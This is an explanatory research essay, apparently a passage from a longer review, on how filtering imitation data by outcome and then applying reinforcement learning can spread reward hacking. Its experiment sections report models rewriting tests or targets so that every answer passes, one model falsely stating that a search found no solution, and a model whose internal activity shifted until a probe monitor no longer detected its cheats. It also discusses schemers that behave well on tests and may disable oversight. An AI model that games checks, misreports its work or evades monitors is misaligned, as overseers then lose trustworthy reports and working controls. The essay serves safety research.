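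GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred plain Mixtral to the 10-nat teacher about 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher about 89%. It also judged plain Mixtral more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96% of pairs.

Ten nats corresponds to selecting about one record in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations the model was trained on had a teacher who kept answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the teacher's behaviour differed more from people's than from the model's. They didn't check Mixtral's training data, so this remains a plausible guess.

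Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens with the same total divergence budget halved the divergence per token. However, the empty replies stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. Total divergence is therefore a better warning than divergence per token. Similarly, the company should count the selection applied to a whole account.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a trained policy can shift an imitator into a simple pattern with little KL divergence. However, the proof relies on behavior that is simple because it maximizes reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't why the silence was simple. Even their smaller KL budget allows far more selection than a light filter applies.

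### Filtering people's records and filtering a model's samples

In practice, the order of copying and filtering matters for the company. Suppose no clerk has ever pretended to be a court officer, but a clone of the clerks does so on one account in 1,000 because of copying errors, and always gets the money when it does.

If the company filters the clerks' 10,000 accounts, the 5,000 it keeps contain no such pretense, because D(a) is zero and the limit from earlier, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, makes Q(a) zero too. The new clone may still make the error about once in 1,000 accounts, but nothing has selected for it.

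If the company instead lets the clone handle 10,000 accounts and keeps the better half, all 10 pretenses pass the filter and make up 0.2% of the kept records. The next clone will learn them as part of its job. The limit still holds in the form Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q, where M is the clone's own distribution, but it limits only the distance from the clone. The density ratio relative to the clerks is infinite.

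Filtering limits how far the training data can move from its source. If that source is a model rather than human records, filtering doesn't limit how far the data is from human behavior. Filtering the model's output by the sum recovered also favors any copying errors that increase that sum. The same problems arise when a developer fine-tunes a coding agent on another model's successful runs, however light the filter.

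Cohen and colleagues propose basing the safeguard on the more cautious imitator described earlier, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which asks the demonstrator for help when its plausible models of that person disagree. If one model gives a letter a 70% probability and a call 30%, while another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator uses the lower figure for each action. It writes 60% of the time, calls 30% of the time, and asks the clerk for help the remaining 10%.

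As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. The designers can make this condition as likely to hold as they want by having the imitator count more models as plausible, but it will then ask more questions. When the condition holds, any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is within the same divergence of the demonstrator, which is the step that failed in the coin example.

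Filtering the imitator's output would also be safer. If each account involves a single choice, and clerks handle the share θ of accounts on which the imitator asks for help, no behavior can become more than (1 + θ)/q times as common as it is among the clerks. With θ = 0.1 and q = 0.5, that limit is 2.2, and the false claim to be a court officer never appears.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the design on a toy travel agency, where an employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million possible versions of the employee's tastes. A client would leave if there was strong enough evidence that someone was choosing differently from her. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Three steps in eight involved a client's request, so it asked for help with about one request in 25.

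The same method is far from feasible for a language model because there are too many possible demonstrators to track. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a group of separately trained models, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, since the group might leave out an important plausible model.

### Which motives a filter favors

Even two policies that write identical letters may write them for different reasons, and the reasons can matter later. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post on a method for predicting AI motives, starts from the process that selects a system's behavior. It asks which patterns inside a network would take the actions in training that best secure their own influence after training. Three kinds of pattern qualify:

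- Fitness-seekers want that influence for itself, or want something close to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want it as a means, because it gives them power to pursue some other long-term goal.
- Kludges want a collection of things that happened to be rewarded, such as passing tests or pleasing the user.

At their best, all three behave alike during training. Afterward, a schemer may try to disable oversight, while a kludge probably won't competently pursue any unprecedented strategy.

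*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains why some researchers take seriously the possibility of schemers, systems that perform well in training as a way to gain power. If this is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of goals would lead a system to perform well, and developers want only a few of those goals. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human system that understands its own situation and is trained by standard methods, including human feedback, on long real-world tasks. He also gave reasons for a lower figure. Schemers have to do extra reasoning, which may hurt their performance, and training may select strongly against them.

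One pass over the clerks' records doesn't fit this picture well. Cloning selects patterns in the network for how accurately they predict the letters, as it would with no filter, and not for whether they got money from a debtor. The outcome filter selects among the clerks' motives.

Light filtering by outcome can leave the mix of motives behind the examples almost unchanged and still remove the examples from which a clone would learn which motive is usual. Suppose that clerks who care only about having accounts marked as paid handle 1,000 of 10,000 accounts. They mark even hopeless accounts as paid, so all 1,000 pass the filter. The other clerks handle 9,000 and honestly write off 500. Dropping those 500 raises the first group's share only from 10% to about 10.5%. But the write-offs were also the clearest evidence of what most clerks cared about. The two groups may write much the same letters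 on ordinary accounts, and every remaining entry on a hopeless account is false.

Repeated filtering of the clone's own work fits the behavioral selection model much better, because a pattern's results then determine how much of it survives. If one pattern always passes and everything else passes 95% of the time, the odds of that pattern rise by about 5% a round. Starting from 1% of accounts, it would take about 90 rounds to reach half, assuming that each clone copies perfectly. That would take about 90 years at a company that retrains once a year, but reinforcement learning could get there quickly because it can make thousands of updates.

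The follow-up post also warns that the model omits how a system's motives change when it reflects on them, which may be the dominant influence. It adds that motives may keep changing after deployment as AI systems gain memory and communicate with one another. Neither concern depends much on light filtering, such as dropping 500 accounts.

The company could learn something about its clone's motives by giving it accounts that are certain to be hopeless and checking what it enters in the books. This would expose a habit of false entries the clone learned from the kept records. The company would learn less about a schemer this way because, as Carlsmith stresses, a schemer behaves well on tests meant to reveal its motives.

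## Experiments with outcome-filtered imitation

To measure a hidden harm, an experimenter needs both the score the filter uses and a separate check on what that score misses. The company has no such check on its clerks' accounts. Nearly all the experiments use games and programming puzzles because researchers can make that check there.

### Human players and misleading scores

Carey tested filtered clones of human players on three simulated tasks, each with a score he knew to be misleading. He compared them with a clone trained on all the records and with a reinforcement learner trained on the score. He evaluated all the agents on a true score that none of them had received.

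| Task | Human records | Misleading score | What the reinforcement learner did | Filtered clones compared with a clone of all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley quickly | 901 | How far right the car is at each moment | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished | Somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
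| Play video pinball without trapping the ball | 380 | The game's own score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing | Somewhat worse |

In all three tasks, the reinforcement learners gamed the misleading score, and the filtered clones beat them on the true score. This fits the closeness account, since that misleading score shaped both kinds of agent but the clones had only human play to copy.

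The hopping task shows why a score can be a good filter but a bad reward. Human players who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so ranking by lean picked out better episodes. The reinforcement learner went far beyond the range of human play, into a region where leaning further means falling over. In the terms used earlier, the covariance between the density ratio and the hidden value was positive among the human records, and filtering only selects from those records.

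Carey's theorems gave a guarantee only for Pinball, because harm is the only thing its score leaves out. Filtering still did somewhat worse than plain imitation there. That doesn't contradict the guarantee, which did not include an improvement.

The results are weak evidence about light filters. The large gain came at q = 0.01, which is 6.6 bits of selection. That filter leaves about 38 of the 3,835 hopping records and would leave only about four pinball records. Carey didn't compare the filtered clones with clones of random subsets of the same size, so the poorer results on the other two tasks may come from having less data rather than from selecting by outcome. It is also somewhat unclear which filters he ran, since his methods description gives retained shares from 0.125 to 0.5, but his results chart covers 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

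The hopping clones also departed from the theory by using the average of their predicted movements at each joint. An average of human movements may be a movement that no human made, and the 1/q limit doesn't cover it.

### Cheats that passed the test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) filtered records made by a model. The task is to combine a few numbers with arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test that checks the answer, and it returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that anything passes. The proxy score is whether the test passes, and the true score is whether the answer solves the original puzzle. The researchers never used the true score as a reward in the main experiment.

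The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 187 of those (1.2%) had passed by cheating. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did so when it couldn't find a solution.

The filter kept about 97.5% of the attempts, which is 0.04 bits of selection. Every successful cheat passes a filter like this, so cheats must have made up about 1.17% of the teacher's attempts before filtering, and the filter raised their share only to about 1.2%. The filter's main fault was that it couldn't tell cheats from honest solutions.

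The filter may have had a larger effect on the puzzles that the teacher, o4-mini, couldn't solve. It dropped about 400 attempts. If all of those were honest failures, o4-mini cheated on about a third of the puzzles it couldn't solve, but it cheated in every kept attempt at those puzzles. The clerks' records from bad months have the same flaw, since every record that was kept was false.

The students, smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, nevertheless almost never cheated right after imitation. Small models presumably get stuck on these puzzles more often than o4-mini does, so a student that had learned to cheat whenever it got stuck would have cheated often. Either 187 examples were too few to teach that rule or the students didn't notice when they were stuck. This is mild evidence that real networks can behave much better than the worst case in the bad-month example.

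The cheating appeared in the next stage of training, when Khalifa and colleagues trained the students on new puzzles by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the test and a small one for correct formatting. The paper compares three ways of preparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Cheating afterward |
|---|---|
| No imitation | Did not learn to cheat |
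| Imitation of the 15,599 attempts that passed | 96% |
| Imitation of the same attempts with the cheats removed | Near zero |

The clean version also solved the most puzzles honestly, about 78%. The paper has no student trained on all 16,000 attempts, so it shows the effect of the 187 cheats but not of the outcome filter. An unfiltered student would probably have turned out much like the filtered one, since cheats were almost as common in its data, but that data would also have included about 400 examples of the teacher failing without cheating.

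Reinforcement learning can amplify a rare cheat because the cheat always passes. In the paper's setup, each training step covers 32 puzzles with eight attempts at each, so a model that cheats 1.2% of the time produces about three rewarded cheats per step. A model that cheats once in 100,000 attempts would produce about one every 400 steps. The cheating rate grows much like the rate of the clerks' threats under repeated filtering. If honest attempts pass half the time and each round keeps only the passing attempts, the cheating rate rises from 1.2% to 96% in 11 rounds.

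Results varied among other models given the same 15,599 attempts. Qwen3-8B also passed 96%, while Qwen3-4B and Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20% and Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. Two more models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat through reinforcement learning without an imitation stage, so contaminated records aren't necessary for cheating.

The records did affect how a model cheated. After imitating o4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, which was one of the teacher's methods. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had no teacher, always changed the target. In one example the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. The larger model wrote that a search had found no solution, although 83 − 96/6 − 10 works, and made the test accept anything.

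Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats among 2,000 training examples, using 5%, 10% and 20% with three small models. A one-bit filter could at most double the share, as from 5% to 10%, so comparing those two shares comes close to measuring how a doubled density ratio affects cheating after reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-3B, the rate of cheating leveled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at roughly 45–52% with the two higher ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, it ended near 80% with all three shares and only got there sooner with the higher ones. So doubling a rare behavior in the records can more than double it after further training, or make no lasting difference.

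The starting rate of cheating is also a poor predictor of later cheating by itself. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and noted when cheating first reached half of all attempts. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. For the same starting model, the time changed substantially with the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate, and it also differed substantially between runs with identical settings. The 96% in *Countdown-Code* therefore depends as much on the training recipe as on the 1.2%.

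The filtered students stayed close to their teacher until reinforcement learning began, which is the important fact for the two accounts of safety. The k/q bound covers the clone that imitation produces, but it does not protect against later training on the same flawed score. If the demonstrators ever cheated, a clone of unfiltered records is not protected against such training either.

The removal that worked was also a very light filter. It dropped 187 of 15,599 attempts, about 0.02 bits of selection, but the researchers chose those attempts by how the model had passed. Some developers already check how runs passed. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model with 35 billion parameters, warns that filtering by reward or pass rate may turn exploitative runs into positive examples. Its developers screen runs with automatic detectors, have each one reviewed in context, and apply the same safeguards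 when they select training data. In an audit of 4,352 runs they confirmed four cheats, all from repeated attempts at one task. That rate is under 0.1%, much lower than o4-mini's. But an average rate can hide cheats that cluster in one task, because a clone could learn to cheat on that task and nowhere else.

### Honest answers to a prompt that encouraged cheating

Training can make a model cheat more even when every cheating answer has been removed from the data. One group of researchers trained GPT-4o-mini only on honest answers to programming problems, and the model cheated more often afterward.

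Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A solution could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one, which the researchers counted as cheating. They first told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it cheated 28% of the time, according to a language model judge. The researchers took ten answers to each problem, selected for honest ones, and discarded any remaining cheats. They also checked by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.

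They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction removed, so that the model saw an ordinary request followed by an honest answer. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the instruction and trained on the same answers, cheating fell. So the increase depended on pairing the answers with a different request from the one that had produced them.

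In two further arms, the researchers trained only on cheats. Cheats without the instruction to cheat raised cheating the most. Honest answers without the instruction raised cheating nearly as much as cheats with it. One reader objected that this last comparison is misleading, because a model trained on cheats under an instruction to cheat may learn mainly to follow instructions. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but cheating still rose above the original model's rate.

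The same 146 examples affected other models differently. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both of which cheated often to begin with. Every model, though, cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

The researchers think the reasoning in the answers was responsible. Each example included the model's thinking before its code, and a judge found that half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered a workaround for the wrong test and then wrote the correct function. A filter on final answers keeps such thinking, and the model learns it by imitation. Learning to think about the tests could outweigh learning to answer honestly in a model that rarely cheated. The honest endings could matter more for a model that already thought about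 the tests often, which would explain the fall in GPT-4.1.

Some readers suggested that the trait passed between models of the same family, which can happen through data that shows no obvious sign of it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the examples came from GPT-4o-mini and still changed the other models. Others suggested that filtering removes the problems where cheating comes naturally, leaving problems where the model talks about cheating but doesn't do it. On those problems, the talk may be the most cheating-like thing the model can do. One of the researchers answered that with ten tries per problem they could often keep an honest answer even where cheating was common. Several readers asked for a run on the code alone, without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed this would be valuable. Until then, the explanation by reasoning is plausible but unproven.

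The experiment is small, and the researchers confirmed the effect only on these programming problems and a multiple-choice version of them. The multiple-choice version removed one doubt, because the model chose between two given solutions and no judge had to decide which was a cheat. The researchers also said the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

The result fits neither account well. On the no-objective account, outcomes are the dangerous input, but here the selection by outcome ran entirely against cheating. On the closeness account, a filter that dropped 28% of the answers would apply about half a bit of selection, so no kind of answer could become more than about 1.4 times as common. That limit may well have held, but it is relative to GPT-4o-mini under an instruction to cheat. The closeness account needs the original records to come from a source that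 behaves well in both its reasoning and its results, and these records did not.

The debt company could make the same mistake by telling its clerks to recover the money by any means and then deleting every account that contains a threat. The remaining letters would all be legal, but the clerks' notes on those accounts might still be full of plans to frighten people, which would matter if the clone also trained on the notes.

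### Discarding cheats during reinforcement learning

A developer can also filter while a model is learning from its own attempts. At each step, a monitor flags the attempts that cheat, and the developer leaves them out of the update. Researchers call this screening. Because every update depends on results and the model's new behavior feeds the next round, screening is much more like filtering the clones repeatedly than filtering the clerks' files once.

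Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole. The environment checked each answer by calling a function named in the prompt, and the model could replace the check by defining its own version of that function. Without any intervention, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs. When the researchers used perfect labels to keep every cheat out of the updates, cheating still took over in four runs out of ten.

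This happened because the labels flagged an answer as a cheat only if the model had both replaced the check and failed to solve the problem. A correct answer that replaced the check passed the screen and earned the full reward. Correct answers could therefore reinforce the habit of replacing the check, and that habit produced a cheat whenever the model couldn't solve a problem. Screening removed those cheats from the update but didn't make them less likely. Similarly, a filter that removed threats only from accounts where the threat had worked would still leave the clone unsuccessful threats to copy.

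An earlier version of the work, *Steering RL Training*, suggested that screening was nearly sufficient. With perfect labels and three runs, the trained model cheated 0.9% of the time, compared with about 79% without intervention and almost never before training. But attempts to replace the check kept increasing, even though the screen removed every successful cheat. The later experiments used ten runs instead of three and trained for 400 steps instead of 200. Either change could explain why the breakouts became visible, so a reassuring result from three short runs should be treated with caution.

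In the earlier version, penalizing flagged cheats worked slightly better than screening them out, reducing cheating to about zero. Unlike screening, a penalty makes the flagged behavior less likely, but it can also teach the model to evade an imperfect monitor. Wong and colleagues penalized a model using a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, and found that the activity shifted until the probe no longer detected the cheats. Screening with the probe caused no such shift, although some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe had always missed.

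Stricter filtering isn't necessarily safer, either. In one run from the earlier version, an inaccurate probe came to flag more than half of all attempts. So few were left in each update that the cheats it missed made up a large part of what the model learned from, and cheating took over. The 1/q limit reflects the same effect, since each surviving record counts for more as the retained share shrinks. Yet Wong and colleagues recommend a sensitive monitor that also flags many innocent attempts, because it catches the correct answers that replace the check. The two findings are compatible because a larger filter helps if the extra records it drops share the bad habit, and hurts if it drops good records while missing bad ones.

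### Light filtering of human records

None of these experiments isolates the effect of lightly filtering human demonstrations by a flawed score. Carey's comes closest, but it has no control for the amount of data, and its clear gain came from a heavy filter. The robot studies with human demonstrators, described in the first section, measured whether the robot succeeded at its task, but not anything that this measure left out. In the other experiments, a model supplied the records instead of people.

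*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) makes something like the missing comparison for selection at the moment of use. It studies best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a scoring model picks the best. The scoring models were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 examples of a known true reward's preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some settings, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell as the number of answers grew, and this was clearer when the scoring model had less data or noisier labels. A softened version, which doesn't always take the top-scoring answer, could reach about the same peak and then stay nearly level.

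Best-of-n can be measured on the same scale as a filter. Picking the better of two answers is equivalent to the training weights described earlier that rise evenly from 0 to 2. Picking the best of four applies about 0.9 bits of selection, nearly as much as keeping the top half, but its largest density ratio is 4 instead of 2. A peak in true reward means that some selection helped and more selection hurt, as in the branch-office figures. But the paper also suggests that when the scoring model has a large training set, errors in the score may show up early, so that true reward falls as soon as selection begins. These results also come from a model's answers under a learned score, so they aren't direct evidence about a clone of human records.

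A direct experiment would need at least three clones of the same people: one trained on every record, one on a random half, and one on the half with the best scores. The random half separates the effect of losing data from the effect of selecting for high scores. Including a condition that the clones can see but can't choose, like the good and bad months, would also help, because without one the experiment couldn't detect the failure that breaks the 1/q limit.

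The experiment's size is probably one reason nobody has run it. If a harm occurs in 0.2% of the clerks' accounts and the filter doubles it, a researcher needs about 12,000 episodes from each clone for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. For a harm that rises from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 would be enough. The 1,000 puzzles that Khalifa and colleagues held out for validation were enough to detect cheating rising to 96%, but they could easily miss a doubling from 1%.
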